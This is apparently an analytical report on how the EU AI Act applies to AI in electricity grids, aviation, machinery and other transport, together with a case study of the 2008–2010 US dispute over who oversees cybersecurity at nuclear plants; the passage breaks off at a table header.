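In the draft chapter on regulated products, the European Commission interprets the same definition differently and lets a component qualify through either its purpose or the consequences of its failure. Its example is AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Efficiency is not a safety function, but the software is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. On a strict reading of the two chapters, an optimiser in a household boiler could qualify because of what happens when it fails, but an optimiser for a regional grid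 could not.

If only purpose matters, providers have some control over whether the duties apply, because they set out a system's purpose in their manuals and sales material. A provider can avoid the duties by describing a controller as an efficiency tool. The failure test instead depends on how the system behaves.

### A demand forecaster

A demand-forecasting system predicts how much electricity customers will use so that the grid operator can plan generation and reserves. The Commission lists such systems as outside the high-risk category because other equipment handles the core safety functions.

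The failure test leads to the same conclusion in most cases. If the model underestimates evening demand, the operator can call on reserves or, at worst, disconnect some customers in a controlled way. Several decisions and separate equipment come between the bad forecast and any physical harm.

In another of the Commission's examples, an AI system under human supervision forecasts imbalances between supply and demand, perhaps every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that errors could affect the grid's stability and interrupt supply, but still finds no direct link between the system and potential harm.

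The forecaster's classification could change if its forecasts fed straight into automatic switching. The European Commission treats several AI systems with a combined purpose as one system, including "agentic" systems that coordinate linked actions. A forecaster that formed part of an automatic controller would therefore share the controller's classification, even if the supplier sold the two as separate modules.

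### An anomaly detector

An anomaly detector looks for patterns in grid measurements that might mean trouble, such as power flows that swing back and forth with growing force. AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, the Commission's web page of examples, classifies a detector as high-risk if it is used to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns. A detector is not high-risk if it warns the control room about a coming outage so that staff can switch loads, or if a human operator checks its findings.

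The Commission excludes the outage warning because it is one precaution among several, takes no action itself, and does not cause an outage if it gives a false alarm. The last reason does not address the risk that a detector misses a real danger. But the Commission counts such false negatives as failures in the chapter on products.

The presence of a human operator cannot explain the difference either, because the Commission states elsewhere in the draft that human involvement does not affect whether a system falls within an Annex III use. Human involvement can matter for a separate exemption in Article 6(3), which covers narrow or preparatory tasks, but McCann FitzGerald expects that exemption to be of little use for infrastructure. Directly protecting a grid goes beyond such tasks.

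The examples make most sense if the deciding factor is how much the control room relies on the detector. If it is the only tool that would spot instability in time, it protects the grid and should be high-risk, but if conventional alarms would catch the same problem, it is an extra source of advice. This reading is workable, but it makes the classification depend on other control room equipment, which the supplier may know little about. The classification could also change over time, for example if the operator retires its older alarms after the AI has performed well for a few years.

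### A controller that sets voltages

Grid operators must keep voltage within a set range, which on the highest-voltage lines in continental Europe is normally 90% to 105% of a reference value. A voltage controller uses measurements from across the network to adjust equipment such as transformers and solar inverters. A learned controller is trained on data or by trial and error in a simulation, often to waste less energy while keeping voltages within limits.

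The controller can damage equipment if it pushes voltages too high. Protective devices may also disconnect generators, which can drive the voltage up further and cause more disconnections. A cascade of this kind, which investigators did not attribute to AI, blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025.

None of the Commission's electricity examples is an AI system that sends commands to grid equipment. The controller is also hard to classify because it does several jobs. It keeps voltages within limits, which protects people and equipment, and it reduces losses, which is optimisation. The grid also cannot run without some form of voltage control.

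The argument for classifying AI that runs the electricity grid as high-risk starts from the articles of the Act. Under both the failure test and Article 6(1b), a system is high-risk if its failure endangers people, even if its maker sells it to save energy. Gas appliances are a close parallel, since they also use software meant to improve efficiency to control a hazardous process.

The controller also fits fairly well into one of the Commission's six functions, controlling or limiting harm. The Commission's example of that function is AI that controls and adjusts how infrastructure behaves. Its road-traffic examples support the same conclusion. AI that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while a tool that only analyses traffic flow is not, partly because it does not directly trigger changes. In a related example, the Commission considers what could happen if a traffic control system malfunctioned,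 including accidents and blocked ambulances. A voltage controller also triggers changes directly, and its malfunction could affect far more people.

The argument against relies on Recital 55 and the draft's general tests. The recital describes protection added to a system that can run without it, whereas voltage control is part of running the grid. A supplier could also argue that its product reduces energy losses and that relays (automatic switches that disconnect equipment when voltages become dangerous) provide the protection. The demand forecaster is outside the category for a similar reason.

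A supplier could argue that the worst likely result of a bad command is a power cut. The Commission requires a direct link to physical harm, and it excludes one traffic tool partly because affecting the availability of a service is not enough. People can die in a blackout, for example if a home ventilator stops, but the supplier would call that an indirect effect.

The case for classifying a grid controller as high-risk is stronger if it can move voltages outside safe limits and no independent equipment would stop it in time. Under the Act's binding text, the consequences of failure decide whether a system is high-risk, and neither a recital nor draft guidance can remove that test. It is reasonable to argue against high-risk status for a controller that can make only small adjustments within fixed limits and has separate relays as a backup.

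The relays have to be independent of the controller in practice, though. If both read the same faulty sensor, that one fault could make both fail (a common-cause failure). Relays that protect a transformer by disconnecting it may also make a blackout more likely. Classifying the system carefully would therefore require studying how the controller and its backups fail together. Article 9 requires much the same analysis, but only after a system counts as high-risk, so a supplier that skips the study could wrongly conclude that it didn't have to do one.

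### Who enforces the rules

Each EU country must name at least one market surveillance authority to enforce the Act. These authorities can demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and under stricter conditions its source code. They can also order a company to correct or withdraw a dangerous system. The Act makes financial supervisors the default authorities for AI in banking but sets no default for energy, so a country can choose its energy regulator or another body.

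Under the amended Article 75(1), the AI Office, the Commission's central enforcement unit, has exclusive power over AI systems that use general-purpose models (models able to do many kinds of task) when the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the system. This power does not cover infrastructure systems under point 2 of Annex III. EU lawmakers said national authorities should stay responsible in certain cases, particularly where specific sectoral supervision exists. This makes sense for electricity, since a national body is more likely to know how the local grid works and who runs it.

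The exception covers only systems that fall under point 2, so two products from the same company could have different supervisors. If a developer of a general-purpose model also sold a demand forecaster based on it, the AI Office would supervise the forecaster, which would fall outside point 2, but a national authority would supervise a safety component from the same company. The authorities would have to agree on whether a voltage controller falls under point 2 before they knew which of them was in charge of it. This problem will not arise for controllers that use a specialised model trained only for voltage control.

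Energy law applies no matter which authority enforces the AI Act. EU rules from 2017 require transmission operators to keep voltages within set ranges and to plan for the sudden loss of a major line or generator. National energy regulators check that network companies meet their obligations. NIS2 also requires these companies to manage cybersecurity risks, and a 2024 code sets further cybersecurity rules for cross-border electricity flows.

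These laws mostly concern the operator and the condition of its network. An operator cannot excuse dangerous voltages by blaming its software. If a voltage controller is not high-risk under the AI Act, an authority is still responsible for the grid, but the Act's requirements for training data, automatic logs and human override would not apply. An energy regulator might not examine the model until something had gone wrong.

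EU countries have chosen different kinds of authority to enforce the AI Act. Germany's government chose the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates electricity and gas networks, as its main AI authority. Ireland included its energy and water regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, among the authorities it named in 2025. Italy gave market surveillance to its National Cybersecurity Agency in a 2025 law. This puts AI enforcement closer to grid experts in Germany and Ireland than in Italy, where it is closer to software experts.

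The Act requires these authorities to have enough staff with expertise in AI, data, cybersecurity and safety risks. The designations do not show whether an authority has these staff, or how many of them could examine a voltage controller. Lawmakers gave delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the duties for high-risk AI.

Coordination will matter most where the AI authority and the energy regulator are separate. Under the amended Act, an AI authority must consult the authorities responsible for other EU law before giving guidance in a field that law covers, but only "as appropriate". This resembles the weaker duties to consult that Freeman and Rossi found in US law. Italy's cybersecurity agency could advise companies on grid controllers without having to explain why it disagreed with the energy regulator. Germany has both roles in one agency, which makes consultation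 easier, but the agency's grid engineers and AI specialists still have to work on the same cases.

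## The EU AI Act in aviation and machinery

An electricity company that uses a high-risk AI system will have to follow both the AI Act and energy law, while an aircraft maker mostly has to follow aviation law. Aircraft, trains, ships' equipment and road vehicles have been in Section B of the Act's Annex I from the start, and machinery joined them in July 2026. The Act's requirements apply to these products only when the Commission writes them into sector law.

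### How Section B works

Under Article 6(1) of the Act, the AI in a product is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if sector law requires an outside body to assess the product. This test covers both Section A and Section B. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification therefore also discuss cars and aircraft, as ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* reported.

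For Section B products, Article 2(2) limits the Act to Article 6(1), Article 60a on real-world testing and Articles 102 to 112. The Act's duties on training data, logs and human oversight do not bind the manufacturer, so the authorities that enforce the Act have no such duties to check.

Articles 102 to 109 of the AI Act amend eight transport laws. When the Commission adopts detailed rules on AI safety components under one of these laws, it must take into account the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. The amendments have applied since 27 July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus entered into force.

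| Article of the AI Act | Law it amends | What that law covers |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | Regulation 300/2008 | Aviation security, such as airport screening |
| 103 | Regulation 167/2013 | Tractors and other farm and forestry vehicles |
| 104 | Regulation 168/2013 | Motorcycles and other light vehicles |
| 105 | Directive 2014/90 | Equipment on board ships |
| 106 | Directive 2016/797 | Trains, track and signalling |
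| 107 | Regulation 2018/858 | Approval of cars, vans, lorries and buses |
| 108 | Regulation 2018/1139 | Civil aviation |
| 109 | Regulation 2019/2144 | Safety features of motor vehicles, including automated driving |

The duty to "take into account" the requirements is fairly weak. The Commission must consider them but can depart from them if it has reasons. It has no deadline, and the duty arises only when it decides to write rules, so it could go ten years without adopting rules on AI in trains and not breach the Act. European Union lawmakers wrote in the preamble to the Digital Omnibus that sector laws will incorporate matching requirements "in due course".

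The list also stops at Article 15, so it leaves out the Act's requirements for quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. This matters little in aviation, where other EU law already requires airlines and manufacturers to report safety incidents, but it would matter more in an industry without such rules.

The aviation entry in Section B lists only unmanned aircraft and their equipment, so AI in a passenger jet is arguably not high-risk under the Act. This makes little practical difference, because the duty in Article 108 covers AI safety components across civil aviation, whether or not the Act classifies them as high-risk.

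### Roads and the vehicles on them

In road transport, vehicles come under Section B. AI safety components that manage road traffic come under Annex III, so the Act's duties will apply to them directly from December 2027.

An AI system at a junction might hold a green light for a late bus and send the new timing to an approaching car that uses AI to decide when to brake. If the car hits the bus, the AI Act authority can demand the junction system's logs and training data, while the vehicle authority investigates the car under vehicle law. Neither law clearly requires anyone to test the two systems together.

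Railways and aviation avoid this split. Annex III does not mention rail signalling or air traffic control, which stay under the same transport laws as the trains and aircraft they direct.

### EASA's framework for AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs and drafts the technical rules that the Commission adopts. Under EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742*, the agency would write a general framework for AI that responds to the AI Act, add guidance on how to comply, and then adapt the rules for each area of aviation. It expects to amend 17 sets of rules, on subjects from pilot licensing to air taxis.

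EASA published the general framework on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the framework to existing aviation rules. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, the technical guidance on which the rules build. A paper it presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September lists NPA 2025-07 and the proposed third issue but no second proposal (EASA, 2026).

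The framework will not be binding until EASA finishes that step and the Commission adopts the rules. Until then, EASA can attach special conditions to the certification of any aircraft with novel features that its standards do not cover, so manufacturers cannot put an unexamined neural network in an airliner just because the AI rules are unfinished.

#### Levels of autonomy

EASA sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. One use it is considering, according to Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, is a camera system that recognises a runway. Such a system could fall at any of the upper three levels:

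- **Level 0:** AI collects and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision.
- **Level 1:** AI assists a person. The system outlines the runway on the pilot's display.
- **Level 2:** AI decides or acts under human oversight. The system flies the approach while the pilot watches and can take over.
- **Level 3:** AI operates with little or no human intervention. The system lands the aircraft by itself.

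An autonomous control system could be at Level 2 or Level 3. EASA based its rulemaking on guidance for Levels 1 and 2, so the rules are least developed for systems with the least human involvement. In *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale training magazine article on the proposal, the head of training at a Spanish flight school says that EASA expects no approvals for Level 2 or overridable Level 3 systems before 2035. He expects approval of systems that nobody can override in 2050. These dates are second-hand, so they are only a rough guide.

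The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter limit. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and that rules should not give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work, which would rule out Level 2 in the cockpit. The disagreement is partly about whether a pilot who only watches can take over well in an emergency. EASA accepts that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and expects applicants to show that the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions. If pilots took over reliably in tests, the association's case for a complete ban would be weaker.

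#### The evidence EASA asks for

Engineers check conventional aircraft software by tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it and then testing that code. They cannot do this with a neural network, because its behaviour comes from the training data and no line of code corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise the runway in fog".

EASA therefore adds what it calls learning assurance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, describes the development process as W-shaped. Engineers usually draw development as a V, with design steps down one side and matching tests up the other. EASA's version adds steps in the middle for training the model and verifying what it has learned.

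The applicant starts by defining the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is supposed to work. For the runway camera, these might include visibility, distance, the angle of the sun and the type of runway lighting. The applicant must then show that the data represent those conditions, that the model will perform about as well on new images as it did in tests, and that small changes in an image do not cause large changes in the output.

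Engineers can check coverage by dividing the domain into boxes and examining the data and the model's stability in each. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that this gets harder as the number of conditions grows. If engineers divide each condition into ten ranges, three conditions produce 1,000 boxes, which a test team can probably fill with data, but ten conditions produce 10 billion.

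Ordinary testing has a similar limit. Regulators expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure.

Mathematical proof can replace some of the testing. Researchers used the program Reluplex to prove ten safety properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. Those networks had only five inputs each, while a camera image has millions of pixels, so the method may not work for the runway camera.

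These difficulties help to explain two limits in EASA's proposal. It would initially restrict how critical an AI system's function may be, and it would ban safety-related systems from learning while in service. Manufacturers could still retrain a model offline and install the new version through a documented change process. If someone examines each new version, this would address the problem of a supplier that retrains its model every month after a single regulatory approval.

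#### How the framework compares with the Act

| Subject | AI Act, Articles 8 to 15 | EASA's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Human oversight must suit the system's autonomy | Classifies systems from Level 0 to Level 3 and adjusts the evidence |
| Data | Relevant and sufficiently representative | Also requires evidence of coverage across the operational domain |
| Performance | Appropriate accuracy and robustness | Also requires measured generalisation and a link to the aircraft's safety assessment |
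| Learning in service | Allowed, with controls on feedback loops | Not allowed at first in safety-related systems |
| People | Users must be able to understand, override and stop the system | Also considers whether staff will lose skills |
| Environment | No requirement | Includes an analysis of environmental impact |

EASA's descriptions of the framework cover the main subjects in Articles 8 to 15, and EASA asks for more than the Act requires on most of them. An AI authority working from the Act alone would be unlikely to connect a model's error rate with what happens to the aircraft if the model is wrong. EASA also funded a research project on how to measure generalisation, data coverage and robustness, which suggests it knows where its methods are weak.

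Most of what the framework omits, such as registration in a public EU database, comes from other parts of the Act. These omissions make little difference for a runway camera. They could matter for software that grades pilots in training, another use on Waller's list, but the AI Act may apply to that software directly. Article 2(2) exempts systems from the Act's duties only if they are high-risk because of a product, and AI that evaluates people in vocational training is high-risk under Annex III. An airline could therefore have to deal with an AI authority about its training software, though not about its aircraft.

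#### The 2026 correction

Article 108 originally added the duty to consider the AI Act to the parts of aviation law on aircraft design, air traffic management and drones. The Digital Omnibus added the same duty to seven more articles that lawmakers had missed, which cover crew training, airline operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. The preamble calls the addition a technical correction.

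Because of the omission in the original text, the Commission could have written rules for aerodrome equipment, such as a camera that looks for debris on a runway, without considering the Act. It would have had to consider the Act if the same camera were on an aircraft.

EASA's terms of reference already included aerodromes as an area outside Article 108 that needed AI rules. EASA had therefore already planned to fill the gap by the time lawmakers corrected the text, about two years after adopting the Act.

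### Rail, shipping and road vehicles

Aviation is a favourable case for Section B because EASA both certifies aircraft and drafts rules, and because it published its first AI roadmap in 2020, before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The other transport sectors make rules differently, which affects how easily they can incorporate the Act's requirements.

The Commission had already adopted binding requirements for approving fully automated driving systems in road vehicles in 2022. Manufacturers have to demonstrate safe driving in tests, have their safety management audited and report on performance once vehicles are in use. Those rules were written for the hazards of driving, and the Commission will have to consider the AI Act's requirements when it next revises them. National authorities approve the vehicles, so Europe has no single body like EASA that could build expertise in examining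 driving software.

The European Union Agency for Railways drafts technical specifications that the Commission adopts. A revision of those specifications could add AI requirements, but the agency does not have EASA's long-established role of certifying every new design.

The Commission has less freedom in shipping because EU law on marine equipment relies heavily on standards from the International Maritime Organization, a United Nations agency. A European requirement on training data for a ship's collision-avoidance system would have to fit international rules that the EU cannot change alone.

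The Digital Omnibus gave all these sectors a way to test AI before the rules are ready. Under the new Article 60a, a country may allow manufacturers to test high-risk AI in Section B products in real-world conditions, for instance a train that detects obstacles on a working line. The country must first adopt a framework for such tests and notify the Commission. The manufacturer then agrees a test plan with the authority responsible under sector law. That authority also takes on the supervisory role that an AI authority would have elsewhere.

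These tests are meant to check the system against Articles 8 to 15, even where those requirements do not yet bind the product. Through them, a railway authority could gain practical experience with the Act's requirements before the Commission writes those requirements into rail law. But countries do not have to allow testing, and those that do may set different conditions.

### How machinery moved to Section B

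The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers products from woodworking saws to industrial robots. The Commission did not propose moving it out of Section A. Its November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus contained no change to machinery law, according to a UK government memorandum in the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy. In December the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B, but the final compromise moved only machinery.

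Machine builders had asked for this. VDMA, their German association, argued that at least machinery had to move out of Section A, and said it would rather keep the original text than accept a halfway solution. DIGITALEUROPE reported that economy ministries in six countries, including France, Italy and Poland, were open to moving all of Section A or to similar simplification. Germany suggested giving sector rules precedence wherever they overlapped with the Act.

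The industry also pointed out that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation both require a new assessment after a "substantial modification" but define the term differently. A software update to a robot could therefore count as a substantial modification under one law and not the other. The combined assessment available to Section A products doesn't solve this problem.

Manufacturers also worried about the lack of standards. Under the original Act, a company that could normally assess its own machine would have kept that option only if it applied harmonised AI standards covering all the requirements, and most of those standards did not exist. Without them, the company would have needed an outside body to assess the machine, and few such bodies were approved to assess AI.

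Trade unions opposed the move. industriAll Europe, which represents workers in mining, manufacturing and energy, said the strictest safeguards would no longer apply automatically under Section B. It saw the decision as part of a longer trend. During negotiations on the Machinery Regulation in 2023, lawmakers had already cut from 25 to six the number of machine categories that always need an outside assessment. Germany's trade union confederation warned the country's labour minister about the risks to people who work next to robots, and 32 civil society organisations signed a letter against moving all of Section A.

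### The evidence on cost

DIGITALEUROPE estimated that the two overlapping regimes would cost 2.2 million European manufacturers €31 billion over five years. It estimated that a firm with 50 employees would pay almost €600,000 at first and €150,000 a year afterwards.

At those rates, a firm would spend about €1.2 million in five years, counting four years of recurring costs. A total of €31 billion would cover roughly 26,000 such firms, or a little over 1% of the 2.2 million. The estimates are therefore compatible only if very few manufacturers bear the full cost, so the total is a poor guide to what a typical manufacturer would spend.

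It is also unclear how much of the cost is duplication. In April, DIGITALEUROPE described the €600,000 as a firm's initial compliance cost under the existing arrangement and said the figure followed the Commission's methodology. In its May statement, it called the same amount "duplicative" and cited a study of AI standards from the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. But a firm that has to document its training data under the AI Act will probably have to do so under the amended Machinery Regulation too. Unless the new requirements are weaker, the move saves firms only the work they would otherwise have had to do twice.

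Lawmakers had little independent evidence to compare with these figures. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment for the Digital Omnibus, and the supporting analysis it published accompanied a proposal that did not include the machinery move.

The UK government looked at the change because EU machinery law applies in Northern Ireland. After talking to manufacturers, it concluded that relatively few machines are likely to meet the high-risk threshold at present. If so, both sides overstated the immediate effects, because few companies will save money and few workers will lose protection in the next few years. The number of machines affected should grow as AI takes on more safety functions.

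### What machinery law has to take over

Lawmakers gave the Commission much firmer instructions for machinery than for transport. It must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it can make under an existing law. These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

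To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the rules by about the start of April 2028. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend that by another two. Adoption in April would leave manufacturers four months to adjust their designs, so an earlier date would be much better for them.

Parliament and the Council can reject a delegated act but cannot amend it. If they thought the new rules were too weak, they would have to accept them or leave machinery with no new AI requirements until the Commission tried again. A rejection is therefore unlikely unless the rules are very poor.

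#### If the rules are late

Machines would still be regulated during a delay. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that works on occupational risks, points out that the regulation's essential safety requirements continue to apply. The regulation also covers some uses of AI. It requires an outside assessment for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and requires certain autonomous machines to record data about their safety decisions.

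The trade union officials who described the forklift whose AI brakes failed to recognise a colleague wrote in Social Europe that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's specific obligations. This somewhat overstates the gap in record-keeping, because a new forklift with a self-evolving braking system would have to keep data that could help investigators find out why it missed a person. It is unclear, however, whether a model that stops learning before the machine leaves the factory counts as self-evolving. If it doesn't, these rules would not cover the kind of model that manufacturers are most likely to use for safety.

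The officials' criticism is stronger on training data. Machinery law has no equivalent to the Act's requirement for representative data, so it does not specifically require the forklift's developer to include examples of people stepping out from behind boxes in the training data.

Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to show that they comply. This does not help much while only the quality management standard is available, and a standard cannot impose duties beyond those in the law.

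#### What may be lost even if they are on time

The provisions that the Commission must carry over include the Act's main duties for manufacturers but not Article 26, which sets duties for organisations that use high-risk AI. That article requires employers to assign competent people to oversee the system and to tell workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace.

Under Article 2(2), Article 26 does not apply to Section B products, so a factory that installs a high-risk AI safety system in a robot will not have the Article 26 duties. General workplace safety law still requires employers to train workers and inform them about dangerous equipment, but it does not specifically require them to explain that an AI model decides when the robot stops. The unions have concentrated on the deadline, but the loss of these duties is more certain, because the Commission could follow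 all its instructions without restoring the duties.

The move will extend the requirements to Northern Ireland, where the Machinery Regulation applies under the post-Brexit trade arrangements but the AI Act currently does not. When the Commission adds AI requirements to the regulation, manufacturers selling there will have to meet them even if the UK never accepts the AI Act.

### A middle route for Section A

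Eleven product laws remain in Section A, including those on medical devices, toys and lifts. Article 2(13) gives the Commission a new power to limit duties where sector law already has equivalent ones. This power covers the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and the duties of manufacturers, importers and other suppliers in Articles 17 to 25. It does not cover Article 26, so a hospital will keep its duties as a user of high-risk AI.

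Medical devices will be the main test of whether sector rules can replace requirements in the AI Act. An AI system that adjusts the dose from an insulin pump already has to go through clinical evaluation, and its maker needs a quality management system under medical device law. The Commission could reasonably find that the quality management system meets most of the requirements in Article 17 of the AI Act. It would be harder to show that clinical evaluation replaces the Act's requirements for training data. A trial might show that the pump works well on average without showing that the developer had enough data from children or pregnant women.

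DIGITALEUROPE argues that the AI Act and medical device law are harder to reconcile, because the Act requires companies to reduce risk as far as technically feasible while medical device law accepts risks that the benefits justify. The contrast is smaller than the association suggests, since the Act also allows remaining risks that the provider judges acceptable. Its practical evidence is more convincing. It reports that certification times doubled and costs rose by 260% when the EU last replaced its medical device rules. Even well-designed new requirements can delay useful products if too few bodies are ready to assess them.

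The Digital Omnibus is meant to reduce that bottleneck by letting assessment bodies apply once for approval under both laws, where sector law provides for a joint procedure. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how companies can combine their paperwork.

These routes differ most in what happens if the Commission does nothing. An insulin pump would be subject to all the AI Act's duties from August 2028, including any that duplicate medical law. An industrial robot would have to meet only the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements, and an aircraft only what EASA required when certifying it. Delay is therefore expensive for medical device makers, which gives them a reason to press the Commission to act. Machine builders have much less reason to object to delay, so pressure for the new machinery rules will have to come mainly from trade unions, Parliament and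 national governments.

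## Two US regulators and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants

In 2008, staff at the US nuclear regulator realised that some computers in nuclear power stations would fall outside every mandatory cybersecurity rule. One set of rules covered power stations but exempted nuclear ones, and the other covered only the equipment in nuclear plants that mattered to safety and security. The regulators took until late 2010 to settle who was responsible. The two sets of rules related to each other much as a general AI law relates to a safety regulator's rules.

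### Three bodies and one power station

The dispute was between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the grid's regulators, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private non-profit body that FERC oversees. NERC's standards were the equivalent of a general law here, though within a single industry, because they apply to coal, gas and nuclear generators.

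Both commissions have an interest in the same plant. The NRC's regulations distinguish the systems that make steam, such as the reactor core and its cooling systems, from the balance of plant, which is everything else, including the turbine and generator. A hacker who stopped the turbine would cut off the plant's supply of power to the grid and could also force the reactor to shut down.

### How the gap appeared

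On 18 January 2008 FERC approved eight cybersecurity standards from NERC. Each exempted "facilities regulated by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission". Fertel (2010), in *Oversight and Inspection of Cyber Security Requirements at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, explained that the exemption was based on a belief that NRC regulations already provided adequate protection. Fertel led the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's main association, and was writing to the chairmen of FERC and the NRC.

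The NRC was still drafting its own cybersecurity rule. At a joint public meeting on 8 April 2008, its staff told FERC that the rule would not cover "power continuity systems", meaning equipment that keeps electricity flowing but has no direct role in safety, security or emergency response. That September, FERC proposed to apply the grid standards to whatever the NRC did not regulate.

NRC staff supported the proposal but objected to the word "facility". In NRC's *Comments on the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Proposed Order*, they pointed out that nuclear companies use it to mean the whole site, including the cooling towers and switchyard. Operators could therefore conclude that their entire plant was exempt, which would leave the gap open, so FERC changed the wording.

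### The operators' case and FERC's answers

FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2009), known as Order 706-B, responded to 23 commenters, 17 of which owned or operated nuclear plants. NEI and many of the companies denied there was a gap.

The nuclear industry pointed to its own cybersecurity programme, which all nuclear plants had adopted by May 2008. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had endorsed the programme, and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, argued that inspectors could hold plants to it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) praised the programme but replied that it was voluntary, and that a contractual commitment to a trade association was no substitute for a regulation backed by fines. NRC staff also said they could not enforce the programme for equipment unrelated to safety, security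 or emergencies.

NEI also relied on the NRC's 1991 Maintenance Rule, which requires plants to monitor the upkeep of equipment whose failure could cause a sudden reactor shutdown and of other equipment important to safety. FERC answered that the NRC had considered covering the whole balance of plant and decided against it, partly because commenters said much of the equipment had no connection to public safety. The rule was also a weak basis because maintaining a pump controller well does not prevent a hacker from breaking into it.

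The NRC's new cybersecurity rule covered support systems whose compromise would harm safety, security or emergency functions. NEI thought this included nearly all the balance of plant, because "few, if any" systems served only to keep the power on. Ameren, which ran a nuclear plant, said it could not identify any equipment that mattered to the grid but was not covered by NRC cybersecurity regulation. FERC agreed with NRC staff that the rule's wording covered only part of the balance of plant. The disagreement was partly factual, and nobody had yet checked the equipment at each plant to resolve it.

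The companies also feared contradictory requirements, duplicate inspections and separate staff training. FirstEnergy warned that dividing connected equipment between two cybersecurity schemes could be unsafe. Ontario Power said that Canada had no such problem, because its nuclear regulator has jurisdiction over the whole plant. FERC called the burden "speculative" and noted that no commenter had identified an actual conflict between the two sets of rules. It suggested that a plant could write one operating manual to satisfy both.

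### A default rule with exceptions

On 19 March 2009, FERC issued Order 706-B, which put the entire balance of plant under the grid standards rather than trying to list the equipment that the NRC had left out. A plant could then ask NERC for an exception for any item that the NRC's cybersecurity rule covered. A turbine controller that nobody had classified fell under NERC's oversight by default. The plant would still assess which equipment was critical, so not every device would need full protection.

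The NRC issued its own rule eight days later. Its commissioners had approved the text in December 2008, eight months after NRC staff described the gap to FERC. The text did not clearly cover the rest of the balance of plant.

### The memorandum and the survey

On 30 December 2009 the NRC and NERC signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* on how to share the work. Each body alone would punish violations involving the equipment it regulated, and the two would consult on every request for an exception. NERC also had to consult the NRC before imposing a sanction or remedy on a plant, in case the measure endangered the reactor. Much of the memorandum is about secrecy. NERC staff needed background checks, including FBI records checks, before they could see protected security information.

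The agreement left open which body would oversee which devices, so NERC organised what it called a bright-line survey. After regional workshops, each plant would have 30 days to list its systems that contained digital equipment. NERC would visit sites to check the lists if necessary, and the two bodies would then divide oversight between them.

FERC's *Order Addressing Compliance Filing and Approving Implementation Plan* (2010) approved a timetable. Plants would generally have to comply 18 months after FERC's approval or 10 months after the sorting was complete, whichever was later. Work that required a refuelling shutdown would get more time. NERC expected to finish sorting within eight months, so both periods would end in September 2011.

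Exelon, a large nuclear operator, objected that the plan had no allowance for delay and that 30 days was too short for the survey. FERC replied that if the sorting finished late, the compliance date would move back too. This protected the operators, but it meant the equipment could go without enforceable rules for as long as the sorting took. FERC's main safeguard was to require NERC to report any delay and propose a new date.

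### How the NRC ended the dispute

By June 2010 the industry was arguing that the same equipment affected both the grid and reactor safety. Fertel reasoned that a cyberattack on a nuclear plant would disturb the grid by making the plant trip, or shut down suddenly. A trip also tests whether the reactor can shut down safely, so he argued that equipment that could cause one was "important to safety" and already came under the NRC's rule. He asked for the NRC to be the only inspector.

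His reasoning works well for equipment that can trip the reactor, but it is less convincing for equipment that might disturb the grid while the reactor keeps running, such as the generator's voltage control.

In the survey, the plants said that all their balance-of-plant systems fell under the NRC. According to the Electric Reliability Law Blog's *NERC Submits Status Report regarding Nuclear Balance-of-Plant Systems* (2010), NERC told FERC on 15 October that it could not set the boundary between NRC oversight and the grid standards until the NRC confirmed these answers. If the NRC declined to confirm them, the grid standards would apply.

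Six days later, the NRC's commissioners determined "as a matter of policy" that the cybersecurity rule covers balance-of-plant equipment with "a nexus to radiological health and safety". The agency's secretary, Vietti-Cook (2010), informed the staff of this in *Staff Requirements*. The commissioners believed they had the legal power to make this decision and that the decision would improve both safety and efficiency.

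On 26 November the NRC wrote to NERC that no balance-of-plant equipment would fall under the grid standards, as the Electric Reliability Law Blog's *NRC Issues Letter to NERC Regarding CIP Standards* reported. The NRC had rejected the operators' position on the scope of its rule in March 2009 but accepted it 19 months later.

### How long it took and what it cost

| Period | Position of the disputed equipment |
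|---|---|
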